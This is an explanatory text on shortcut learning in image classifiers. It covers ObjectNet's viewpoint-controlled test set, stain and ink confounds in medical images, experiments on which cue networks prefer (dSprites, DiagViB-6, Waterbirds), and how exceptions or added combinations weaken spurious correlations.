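In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to break these habits by telling people how to take each picture. They recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker chose an object they had from a short list and was randomly assigned one of four kinds of room, one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45°) and one of 50 rotations.

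The worker's phone showed an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position. The worker then lined up the real object with the box, usually to within about 20°. Barbu and colleagues showed almost no example pictures, to avoid steering workers towards a particular kind of chair.

The workers took 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000, covering 313 classes. Many of the rejected pictures showed a computer screen, because the worker had no such object at home. ObjectNet is only a test set, and its licence forbids training on it. Every picture has a red border one pixel wide so that developers can find copies in their training data.

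Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to models from 2018, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29% of the ObjectNet pictures right. In a pilot study, seven people named the objects in ObjectNet scenes correctly about 95% of the time.

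That gap has since closed for the largest encoders. *Perception Encoder* (2025) gives these results for models that work much like CLIP but learned from billions of captioned pictures:

| Encoder | Input width in pixels | ImageNet | ObjectNet, shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G | 448 | 85.4% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP2 g-opt | 384 | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder L | 336 | 83.5% | 84.7% |
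| SigLIP2 B | 224 | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| Perception Encoder B | 224 | 78.4% | 71.9% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and this part of ObjectNet has 113. Even so, 88% is far above the 29% reported in 2019. The smallest encoders still do worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but they also take smaller images, which makes small objects harder to recognise. Further training on 22 million captioned videos raised the largest Perception Encoder from 87.1% to 88.2% on ObjectNet, but only from 85.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet. Videos often show an object from several sides, which may have helped, but the new and more detailed captions that came with them may also explain the gain.

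### What caused the drop

The original drop shows that ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on household objects in varied conditions. It can't show how much of the drop came from rotation, viewpoint or background, because all three differed from ImageNet at once, as did the cameras, homes and objects.

Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint. For each class, they ranked the conditions from best to worst by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged these rankings over the classes. Accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They concluded that the three factors explain much of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet, and that choosing only the better conditions mostly reverses it.

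Ranking the conditions separately for each class exaggerates these differences. Suppose a class has 164 pictures, ObjectNet's average for the shared classes, spread evenly over the four rooms, and the network has a 29% chance of being right in every room. With 41 pictures per room, accuracy in the best and worst rooms would differ by about 15 percentage points on average through luck. For three viewpoints, the difference would be about 10 points. The calculation is rough, and luck matters less in classes that the network nearly always gets right or wrong, but a 15-point difference between rooms is weak evidence that the room matters. Pooling all the classes before comparing conditions, such as every upright object with every upside-down one, would be more informative because the random assignment makes those groups otherwise similar.

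Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, found another cause of the drop in accuracy that Barbu and colleagues reported. He drew boxes around the objects in the 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than in his own tests on whole pictures, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. But his scores on whole pictures were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, and he estimates that cropping recovers only 10 to 15 points of the drop they reported.

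Cropping enlarges the object and removes other objects and the background, so Borji's experiment can't separate these effects either. He also didn't crop ImageNet's pictures, and doing so might have raised the accuracy there too. While drawing the boxes, he noticed wrong labels, dim lighting, atypical objects and hands covering part of the object.

ObjectNet's instructions helped to introduce hands as a confound, because some workers had to hold an object to keep it at the assigned angle. Mao and colleagues show a picture of a broom that a standard network labelled "ladle", apparently because of the hand. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that some classes are more likely to be held than others, some come in typical colours, and some are hard to turn. ObjectNet therefore weakens the link between class and viewpoint but doesn't remove it. It does nothing about colour, so a score of 88% is no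 evidence that an encoder would recognise an object in an unusual colour, such as a purple lemon.

### Tissue slides from different hospitals

Medical images come from a few institutions, each with its own equipment and routines. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites models for pneumonia and dementia that depended on hospital identifiers or image quality.

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue, usually purple for cell nuclei and pink for the rest, before looking for tumours. The exact shades depend on the laboratory's chemicals and on the scanner. Suppose hospital A, a cancer centre, supplies 900 tumour images and 100 normal ones, all strongly purple, while hospital B supplies 100 tumour images and 900 normal ones, all paler. The rule "strongly purple means tumour" is right for 90% of these images and about 90% of new images from the same two hospitals, so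 an ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem. At a third hospital that stains everything strongly purple and has equal numbers of tumour and normal images, the rule labels every image a tumour and is right half the time.

Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues included it in WILDS, which tests models under new conditions. They trained a CNN to detect tumour in small patches of slides from three hospitals. It classified 93.2% of new patches from those hospitals correctly, but only 70.3% of patches from a hospital it had not seen. About half the patches contained tumour, so guessing would score around 50%.

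The loss of 23 points doesn't measure dependence on colour alone, because the new hospital also differed in other ways, including its patients and scanner. The loss could also occur without a link between hospital and diagnosis like the one in the invented example. A network may learn the shade of tumours at three hospitals and then be tested at a fourth where healthy tissue has that shade. To study the kind of confound in the invented example, Bender and colleagues had to add a link between hospital and tumour to Camelyon17.

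### Stickers and ink in skin photographs

In skin-lesion data, a coloured object beside the lesion can be a confound. In 2020, Rieger and colleagues described a large set of pictures from ISIC, a public archive of skin images, in which nearly half of the benign lesions had brightly coloured patches next to them and none of the malignant ones did. The rule "a coloured patch means benign" therefore makes no mistakes on that set. It also makes none on a random tenth of the pictures held back for testing, because those include no malignant lesions beside a patch. The rule would be dangerous in a clinic that uses such patches for every patient, because it would classify every malignant lesion as benign.

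Ink can have the opposite effect. Surgeons often mark suspicious lesions with gentian violet, a purple dye, so photographs of melanomas may contain the dye more often than photographs of harmless moles. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial CNN on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without these markings. The CNN correctly classified 90 of the moles (84.1%) as harmless without ink, but only 49 (45.8%) with it. It recognised 22 of the melanomas without ink and all 23 with it.

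The moles were the same in both conditions, so this is much more direct evidence of a shortcut than the loss of accuracy at a new hospital. It doesn't show whether the CNN responded to the purple colour or the shape of the marks. Winkler and colleagues suspected that the CNN had learned to associate ink with melanoma from inked melanomas in the training data. If so, the shortcut would have improved its accuracy on a test set from the same clinics, where most of the inked lesions would also have been melanomas.

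## Which cue a network learns when several predict the label

Winkler and colleagues couldn't tell whether their CNN had learned the colour of the ink or the shape of the marks. Researchers find out which cue a network learns by training it on pictures in which several cues predict the label equally well, then testing it on pictures in which those cues predict different labels.

### Colour, shape, scale and orientation

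In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) based their experiment on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must switch between rules for sorting cards. They used images from dSprites, a set of small computer-drawn pictures that each show one simple shape on a black background. They added colour and chose three classes for each of four cues: colour, shape, scale and orientation.

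In the training set, the four cues always changed together. For example, class 1 might contain only small red triangles tilted one way, and class 2 only medium green squares tilted another way. Only three of the 81 possible combinations appeared, and any one cue was enough to classify every training picture correctly. The test set contained all 81 combinations.

Unbiased accuracy measures how closely a network's answers follow one cue. With *K* cues and *L* classes per cue, the unbiased accuracy for cue *k* is

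acc*ₖ* = (1 / *L*ᴷ) Σ P(answer = *i*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all *L*ᴷ combinations and *i*ₖ is the class that cue *k* indicates. In other words, every test picture gets the label that cue *k* alone would give it, and every combination counts equally.

Here is an invented case with three cues, which gives 27 combinations:

| Class | Colour | Shape | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Triangle | Small |
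| 2 | Green | Square | Medium |
| 3 | Blue | Ellipse | Large |

A network that uses only colour answers "3" to a small blue square, which is right by colour but wrong by shape (2) and scale (1). Scored by colour, it is right on all 27 combinations of colour, shape and scale, so its unbiased accuracy for colour is 1. Scored by shape, it is right only when colour and shape indicate the same class. Three colour-shape pairs do, each in three sizes, so its unbiased accuracy for shape is 9/27, or 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for scale.

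A network can also combine cues. Suppose it takes a majority vote among the three and follows colour when all three disagree. It would still classify every training picture correctly, but it would score 21/27 (0.78) for colour and 15/27 (0.56) for each of the others.

### Colour first, ethnicity first

Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. All three scored close to 1 for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 1/3 for every other cue, like the colour-only network in the example. ResNet-20 also learned to use scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

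A high colour score limits how high the other cues can score, because another cue can exceed 1/3 only through answers that go against colour. If colour scores 0.9, for example, no other cue can score more than 0.43. A second experiment shows the lower ranks more clearly. When colour varied at random and only the other three cues predicted the label, scale became the main cue and the order of the rest stayed the same.

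The next experiment used UTKFace, a collection of about 33,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each cue had two classes, so a network that ignored a cue would score 1/2 on it. All three architectures scored highest on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although no cue dominated as colour had.

The networks classified new faces perfectly when the three cues agreed, but no single cue could account for this. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used another, unlabelled cue. The networks may instead have combined the three cues, since a majority vote would also classify those faces perfectly but would score only 0.75 for each cue. Scimeca and colleagues also conclude that networks tend to rely on skin colour, but the experiment is weaker evidence for that because it didn't vary skin colour separately from facial features or hair.

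### Is the first choice the simplest?

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by simplicity. They build on earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who argued that a network with randomly chosen weights is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. The probability of a function *f* is at most about

2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants and *K*(*f*) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves this limit. If "sort by colour" is a simpler rule than "sort by angle", many more settings of the weights should implement it, and training should be more likely to end at one of them.

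No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Scimeca and colleagues instead measured how many weights ResNet-20 needed to fit the labels with less than 1% error, by training narrower and wider versions of the network.

| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

This is the order in which ResNet-20 preferred the cues. Four cues can be ranked in 24 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But how easy each cue is to learn was measured on one dataset, with the same architecture whose preference it is supposed to explain, so the explanation is nearly circular.

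The evidence about the weights is more mixed. For each cue, Scimeca and colleagues trained networks to use it by giving them all the combinations, labelled by that cue. They then studied how the loss, the penalty that training reduces, changed as they moved the weights away from each solution. The loss stayed low over a wide area around the colour solution but rose steeply around the orientation solution. On faces, however, the loss was steeper around the gender solution than around the age solution, even though the networks preferred gender to age.

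They also shifted each network's weights by a random amount and retrained it on pictures in which all the cues agreed. The colour network went back to using colour even after large shifts, while the others drifted towards colour. The colour network tolerated the largest shifts, followed by the shape, scale and orientation networks, whereas ResNet-20 had preferred scale to shape. They then connected pairs of solutions by paths of weights that all classified the training pictures correctly. The network kept using colour along almost the whole path from the colour solution to the orientation solution.

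These results fit the idea that colour solutions are more common, but the evidence is correlational. Nobody made colour solutions rarer or steeper and then checked whether the preference for colour changed.

### Predicting when a network will switch

A later theory makes a more demanding prediction. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way of describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of using a rule is

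cost = *D* + *N* · *c*,

where *D* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training pictures and *c* is the average number of bits per picture needed to encode the label given the rule's prediction. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per picture, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.1 bits per picture. Colour is cheaper up to 2,250 pictures, and shape is cheaper after that.

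Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits that networks had to sort into low and high numbers. They estimated *D* for each cue from how quickly a network learned it when no other cue was informative. They used these estimates to predict how many training pictures would make a network switch from one cue to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments.

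More data didn't always help. In some experiments the pictures also had small watermarks, which predicted the label better than the digit did but took many examples to memorise. With enough pictures, the networks stopped relying on the digit's shape and used the watermarks instead.

The theory implies that, in the experiment with coloured shapes, adding more pictures of the same kind would not stop a network from relying on colour. All four cues predicted the label perfectly, so *c* is zero for each of them and the preferred rule stays the same however large *N* becomes.

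Marty and colleagues assume that a network uses one cue or another, but the networks they trained shifted gradually between cues. Their *D* also measures how easily a particular kind of network learns a rule, so it isn't a property of the cue alone. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) provides direct evidence that which cue is learned depends on the network. Its experiments used collages of two small pictures, both of which predicted the label, and changed only the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. One learned activation function made the network favour the first picture, and another made it favour the second.

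Most work of this kind uses small networks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that researchers had mostly applied existing measures of simplicity to simple models, without validating them on large ones.

### DiagViB-6: six factors in pairs

DiagViB-6, the test suite by Eulig and colleagues, covers more factors. Each picture shows one handwritten digit on a grey background, and software controls the digit's position, hue, lightness, scale, shape (which digit it is) and texture. The digit's strokes are filled with random crops from photographs of tiles, wood, carpet, bricks and lava.

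In the fully confounded condition, a network learns to predict one factor while a second always matches it. With three classes per factor, the training set might contain only blue 2s, red 4s and green 3s, while the other four factors vary freely. The test set contains the six missing combinations, such as red 2s. A network trained to predict the digit gets these right if it learned shape and all wrong if it learned hue, so accuracy can fall well below the 33% expected from guessing. Each of the six factors can be the target with any of the other five as the confound, which gives 30 pairs. The results form a matrix with targets as rows and confounds as columns.

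The table averages each row over the five confounds and also shows accuracy in a control condition without a confound. Eulig and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 from scratch. For the ResNet-50, they started from weights trained on ImageNet and trained only the last layer.

| Factor to predict | ResNet-18, no confound | ResNet-18, confounded | Pretrained ResNet-50, no confound | Pretrained ResNet-50, confounded |
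|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 100% | 99% | 68% |
| Hue | 100% | 74% | 99% | 85% |
| Lightness | 99% | 57% | 94% | 72% |
| Shape | 100% | 41% | 83% | 33% |
| Scale | 99% | 33% | 74% | 28% |
| Texture | 62% | 2% | 54% | 10% |

ResNet-18 used position as a shortcut for every other factor and never used texture as one. When hue was the confound, its accuracy on shape was 0%, which agrees with the preference for colour over shape on dSprites. The network scored low on texture partly because texture was hard for it to learn; it identified only 62% of textures even without a confound. But a wider ResNet identified 86% of them without a confound and still scored only 2% with one, so a network can ignore a cue that it is able to learn if an easier one is present.

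The two accuracies for a pair, such as shape confounded with hue and hue confounded with shape, usually add up to about 100%. This is nearly inevitable, because the two tasks use the same kind of training pictures with the labels renamed, and when the two factors conflict in a picture, an answer can match only one of them.

The pretrained ResNet-50 relied less on position and often used hue instead. Eulig and colleagues suggest that ImageNet training had made its features partly invariant to position, since ImageNet's labels carry little information about where an object is. Both networks were given the same images, so which cues a network relies on most depends on what it has already learned as well as on the images.

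Which cue a network learns also depends on how far apart the classes are. Eulig and colleagues chose clearly different hues, such as red, green and blue, and nine well-separated positions. Three neighbouring shades of red would presumably have made hue a much weaker cue. They warn that their choice of classes is arbitrary and that the results don't measure a factor's general ability to act as a shortcut.

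### Measuring ease separately from preference

Saying that networks learn the easiest cue explains their preference only if ease is measured separately from that preference. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) did this by measuring how long small fully connected networks took to learn each of two cues alone. One cue was a scatter of dots that was even, concentrated in the centre or concentrated in the corners, and the other was a code made of plus signs and crosses. The networks needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the dots and 849 to learn the code. After training on pictures in which both cues predicted the label, a typical network classified 96% of pictures correctly from the dots alone and 33%, which is chance, from the code alone. Each cue took up 27 pixels, so the preference can't be due to one being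 larger.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how easily colour, shape and texture could be read from a network before training. They passed pictures of coloured, textured shapes through networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier to read each attribute from the output of the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks with two attributes that both predicted the label perfectly. Both AlexNet and ResNet-50 favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the less favoured attribute was harder to read after training than before, so training had partly removed information that predicted the label perfectly.

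This result concerns what a network represents, which isn't always what it uses to answer. Hermann and Lampinen tested use more directly, with strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of pictures. Each string had an easy cue, which a single layer could compute, and a hard cue, which needed several layers. The network relied more on the easy cue when that cue was right 80% of the time and the hard one 90%.

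### Predictive power against availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, described this trade-off in terms of predictivity, which is how reliably a cue indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. Some use of an unreliable cue can be sensible, so they counted as bias only a network's reliance on the cue beyond that of a statistically optimal classifier.

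In one experiment, each image shown to a ResNet-18 contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the class. When both colours predicted the class with 90% accuracy, the network relied more on the larger shape, and this bias grew with the difference in size. At a size ratio of 4, it over-relied on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was the less reliable cue. In experiments without images, the bias was stronger in deeper networks.

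They also derived the trade-off mathematically for a simple two-layer network whose units output zero for negative inputs (ReLU). If *a* is the strength of a cue in the input and *μ* measures how well it separates the classes, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *a* · *μ*. A cue that is right 84% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.0, and one that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.28. If the first cue has a strength of 2 and the second a strength of 1, the products are 2.0 and 1.28, so the network is more sensitive to the first cue even though it is less reliable. If the first cue's strength is only 1.2, its product falls to 1.2 and the network is more sensitive to the second.

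The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it depends on several approximations, including that pictures within a class differ very little. In the same analysis, linear networks had no such bias. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption of small differences and found that even linear networks favour a feature shared by most of the training pictures. Shortcut learning therefore doesn't require a nonlinear network, although nonlinearity may make it worse.

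The most convincing evidence comes from changing how available a cue is without changing how well it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. The networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. They recognised more birds on mismatched backgrounds when the researchers made the birds larger, removed patches of the background or took away its colour. The effect also appeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

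Lim and colleagues tried to measure availability directly in a pretrained ResNet-18. They computed a table *K* that records, for each pair of pictures, how strongly a training step on one would change the network's output for the other. For a list of labels *g*, coded as +1 and −1, availability is

*A* = *g*ᵀ*Kg* / (‖*g*‖² ‖*K*‖).

Availability is high when training on one picture pushes the outputs for other pictures with the same label in the right direction. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the shortcut label had higher availability than the true label. Lim and colleagues had identified the shortcut labels by looking at the networks' predictions, so the result fits the theory but doesn't test whether availability can predict a shortcut in advance.

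### Why texture sometimes wins

Networks relied least on texture with the digits of DiagViB-6 and with Hermann and Lampinen's shapes, but ImageNet-trained CNNs mostly followed texture on the cue-conflict images. Both results make sense if a network's reliance on a cue depends on how easily it can extract that cue from the images. Fur or corn kernels can fill much of a photograph, and style transfer spreads texture over the whole image. In DiagViB-6, texture appears only inside the strokes of a digit, cropped differently each time.

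Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, blended artificial textures, one for each class, into small photographs of ten kinds of object and varied the strength of the texture. They then trained simple classifiers on the raw pixels and on the outputs of six frozen pretrained encoders, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. The table shows average results on pictures whose texture belonged to the wrong class. The last column shows results for classifiers trained on pictures whose texture carried no information about the label.

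| Strength of texture | Confounded: chose the texture's class | Confounded: chose the object's class | Not confounded: chose the object's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60% | 28% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 79% | 16% | 62% |
| 0.35 | 86% | 11% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 8% | 52% |

The classifiers relied on texture more often when it was stronger, as the idea of availability predicts. The last column shows that they could have learned to recognise most of the objects from the encoders' outputs, but they mostly ignored them. Good pretrained features therefore don't protect against a perfect confound in the final classifier's training data. These tests don't show what the encoders would learn if the confound were present during their own training.

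Park and colleagues also tested textured digits. When each digit had its own texture, classifiers trained on ten kinds of fixed features chose the texture's class on an average of 97.5% of pictures in which texture and digit conflicted. One of the ten kinds came from a pretrained ResNet-50, and its classifier must have chosen the texture's class on at least 75% of those pictures for the average to be that high. In DiagViB-6, by contrast, a classifier on a pretrained ResNet-50 almost always ignored a digit's texture in favour of its other attributes.

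The networks were similar, so the difference probably comes from the images. Park and colleagues found that texture was easy to read from all their features, but shape was easy to read from only some. In DiagViB-6, the pretrained ResNet-50 could identify 83% of the shapes but only 54% of the textures.

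## How much variation weakens a confound

Many of the experiments in the previous section linked each hue or texture perfectly to one label. Collected photographs usually contain some exceptions, such as the occasional white school bus. These exceptions weaken a confound, but how much they weaken it is hard to predict from their number alone.

### When colour is the better guide

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on 4,851 pictures of handwritten 0s and 1s, each coloured red or green and labelled 0 or 1. Colour matched the label in 90% of the pictures, with red for 0 and green for 1. The digit's shape was deliberately made to match the label in only 75%. In the test pictures the colour rule was reversed, so 90% of the red ones were labelled 1.

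Take a green 0 from the training data. Its colour favours label 1 by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, while its shape favours label 0 by 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1. If the two labels are equally common, and the two cues are independent once the label is known, the odds multiply:

odds of label 1 against label 0 = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 9 × 1/3 = 3.

Label 1, the one that colour indicates, therefore has a 75% chance of being right. When colour and shape agree, the odds in favour of the label they both indicate are 27 to 1. So the best classifier for these data always predicts the label that colour indicates, whatever the digit. The table shows the results for 1,000 pictures.

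| Which cue matches the label | Training data | Colour rule reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 675 | 75 |
| Colour only | 225 | 25 |
| Shape only | 75 | 675 |
| Neither | 25 | 225 |

Classifying by colour gives the right answer for 900 of the training pictures and 100 of the reversed ones, while classifying by shape gives the right answer for 750 of each. The network that Puli and colleagues trained scored 90% on new pictures that followed the original colour rule and 10% on reversed ones, exactly as calculated for classifying by colour.

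Despite the fall to 10%, the network had found the best available rule for its training data. The result is therefore not evidence that networks prefer colour to shape more than colour's reliability justifies. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, because shape becomes the better guide only if colour matches the label less than 75% of the time.

The calculation doesn't really depend on assuming independence. Colour predicts the label correctly on 150 more training pictures per 1,000 than shape does, and that difference can only come from pictures where the two disagree. As long as both labels follow the same pattern, colour is more likely to be right when they disagree.

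In most photographs, the object predicts the label with much more than 75% accuracy. Puli and colleagues also trained networks on Waterbirds, with 90% of each kind of bird on its usual background. Accuracy was 91% on new pictures with the same link between bird and background, and 66% when they reversed the link. A network trained without any such link scored 90% on the reversed pictures. A network that used only the background would have scored 10% on them, so the first network must have made considerable use of the bird.

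In a test on chest X-rays, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one collection and 90% of the healthy images came from another. Swapping the two collections reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. The X-rays were only 32 pixels wide, which may have made pneumonia hard to see.

All three confounds matched the label 90% of the time, yet accuracy after the reversal was 10%, 37% and 66%. The strength of a correlation is therefore not enough to predict how far accuracy will fall.

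### Varying the strength of the link

The damage also depends on which factor is confounded with the label. Ngweta, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations*, linked several alterations to the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture with probability α if its class was in one group and 1 − α if it was in the other, then swapped the two probabilities for the test pictures. At α = 0.5 the alteration gives no information about the label, and at α = 1 it always reveals the group.

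They used values of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. If the two groups are equally common, the odds that an altered picture belongs to the first group are α to 1 − α:

| α | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 |
| 1 | No exceptions |

Raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the odds about five times as large. If a photograph's other features favour the right group by 30 to 1, they would outweigh the alteration at 0.95 but not at 0.99. At α = 1, nothing in the training data could outweigh it.

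Ngweta and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of two ResNet-18 encoders. One encoder had learned from ImageNet's labels. The other had learned from CIFAR-10 without labels, using SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to differently altered copies of the same picture. Linking the labels to a 15° rotation greatly reduced accuracy with both encoders. Linking them to a fivefold increase in saturation did less harm with the SimCLR encoder.

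Other measurements from the same experiments help explain the difference. The third column below shows how strongly the most responsive single feature correlates with the alteration. The last two columns show the accuracy of classifiers trained only on unaltered pictures, and therefore without a confound.

| Encoder | Alteration | Correlation with one feature | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered |
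|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | Rotation | 0.75 | 87.3% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet labels | Saturation | 0.64 | 87.3% | 69.9% |
| SimCLR | Rotation | 0.37 | 82.8% | 62.0% |
| SimCLR | Saturation | 0.12 | 82.8% | 81.0% |

SimCLR's features barely reflect saturation, so a classifier that uses them can't easily use saturation as a shortcut. SimCLR's usual training recipe changes the colours of the copies it makes of each image but doesn't rotate them, which probably explains why rotation remained a problem. The features of the encoder trained on labels clearly reflected both saturation and rotation.

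This compares a small rotation with a strong change in saturation, so it doesn't show that orientation is generally the more dangerous confound. Ngweta and colleagues also linked the colour green to groups of handwritten digits, and accuracy again fell. That result isn't comparable with the rotation result, because they had trained the digit encoder to predict colour as well as the digit.

### Rare exceptions

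In the coloured-digit data, shape was the less reliable cue. In DiagViB-6, the factor the network has to predict is the more reliable cue, because it always matches the label while the confound has exceptions. When shape and hue were perfectly linked in training, a ResNet-18 recognised none of the digits in new combinations of the two. When Eulig and colleagues broke the link in 5% of the training pictures, the network recognised 98% of the digits in those rare combinations.

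The training set had 43,740 pictures, so 5% is about 2,190 exceptions. If they are spread evenly over the six rare combinations, each has about 360. A rule based on hue gets all the exceptions wrong, whereas a rule based on shape can get every training picture right, so training can reduce the network's error by shifting it from hue to shape.

The other factors also improved considerably with 5% exceptions. With 10% or more, only texture remained vulnerable to shortcuts.

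Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) found much poorer results with the same share of exceptions. In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, they linked all ten handwritten digits to colours or textures in 95% of the training pictures, then tested networks on pictures without these links. Accuracy was 69.8% when only the digit's colour was linked to the label, 50.1% when the background colour was too, and 41.8% when the links involved the textures of both digit and background.

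Stroke thickness was a second confound in these training sets, and it had no exceptions. The digits 0 to 4 always had thin strokes and the digits 5 to 9 always had thick ones, while in the test pictures any digit could have either. A red 3 among mostly blue 3s would still have thin strokes, so the network could not learn about thick 3s from it. With ten classes, the network also has more to learn from its exceptions than with the three classes in DiagViB-6.

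Reddy and colleagues also trained networks only on the pictures without the links. Accuracy was 64.9%, 48.9% and 44.0%, close to the results with all the training pictures. The pictures with the links therefore can't be the whole problem, and there may have been too few without them to teach the digits well. The 98% in DiagViB-6 shows that 5% can be enough, but 5% isn't a safe threshold for other datasets.

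### Missing combinations

Eulig and colleagues also tried adding whole combinations while leaving others out, rather than adding a few exceptions of every kind. Three sizes and three hues make nine combinations, and the fully confounded training set contains three of them. They added one, two or three more and tested the network on those still missing. When it had to predict size with hue as the confound, accuracy rose from 1% with none added to 19%, 42% and 53% with one, two and three added, compared with about 33% for guessing.

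That series uses a different pair of factors from the jump to 98% for shape and hue, so the two aren't directly comparable. Averages over all five possible confounds give a broader picture of what added combinations do for the ResNet-18:

| Factor to predict | None added | One added | Two added | No confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 74% | 83% | 89% | 100% |
| Lightness | 57% | 71% | 76% | 99% |
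| Shape | 41% | 51% | 64% | 100% |
| Scale | 33% | 47% | 59% | 99% |
| Texture | 2% | 8% | 17% | 62% |

Some pairs of features improved less than the average. With two combinations added, accuracy on shape was still only 4% with the worst confound. Models still used position as a shortcut for shape when three combinations were added.

A shortage of pictures that break the original link doesn't explain the limited improvement. If all combinations are equally common, a quarter of the training pictures break the link when one combination is added, and half do when three are added, whereas 5% was enough in the other experiment.

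A network can still rely on hue when some combinations of size and colour are missing from the training set. Suppose small digits are blue, medium ones red and large ones green, and researchers then add small red digits. Red digits can now be small or medium, but blue digits are still always small and green ones always large. The network can therefore use hue for blue and green digits and look at size only when the digit is red. This mixed rule makes no mistakes on the training set, so training does not correct it.

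Five combinations are still missing, and four of them are blue or green. The mixed rule gets those four wrong and may get the fifth, large red digits, right, so its accuracy is at most 20%. The measured accuracy of 19% is close to this, although Eulig and colleagues didn't check which rule their network had learned.

Rare exceptions contradict the shortcut during training, but if a combination is missing, nothing contradicts the shortcut until the test. Whether training includes these contradictions matters more than how much the confound reveals about the label. With 5% exceptions, knowing the hue removes about 79% of the uncertainty about which of three digits a picture shows. With three added combinations, so that each hue is paired with two digits, it removes only about 37%. The network mostly stopped using hue in the first case, even though hue was the stronger clue there.

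### Unseen combinations of object and viewpoint

Training on more of the possible combinations can help a network a great deal with those still missing. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, asked whether a network that had seen one car model only from the front and another only from the side could recognise the first from the side. Their networks had to name both the object's category and its viewpoint.

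One dataset had photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, in six categories and from six directions (36 combinations). Another had realistic renderings of five car models from five ranges of direction between front and side (25 combinations). For each dataset, Madan and colleagues set aside test combinations that included every category and every viewpoint exactly once. They then trained networks on increasing numbers of the remaining combinations.

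The training set always had 70,000 pictures for the toys and 3,400 for the cars, so networks that saw more combinations saw fewer pictures of each. Any improvement therefore had to come from variety. The score was the geometric mean of category accuracy and viewpoint accuracy, so a network that gets 90% of the categories and 40% of the viewpoints right scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Scores on the unseen combinations rose substantially as the training data included more of the other combinations. Scores on new pictures of familiar combinations fell somewhat, because the task had become more varied. An ordinary test set would show only the fall, so the more varied training data would look slightly worse.

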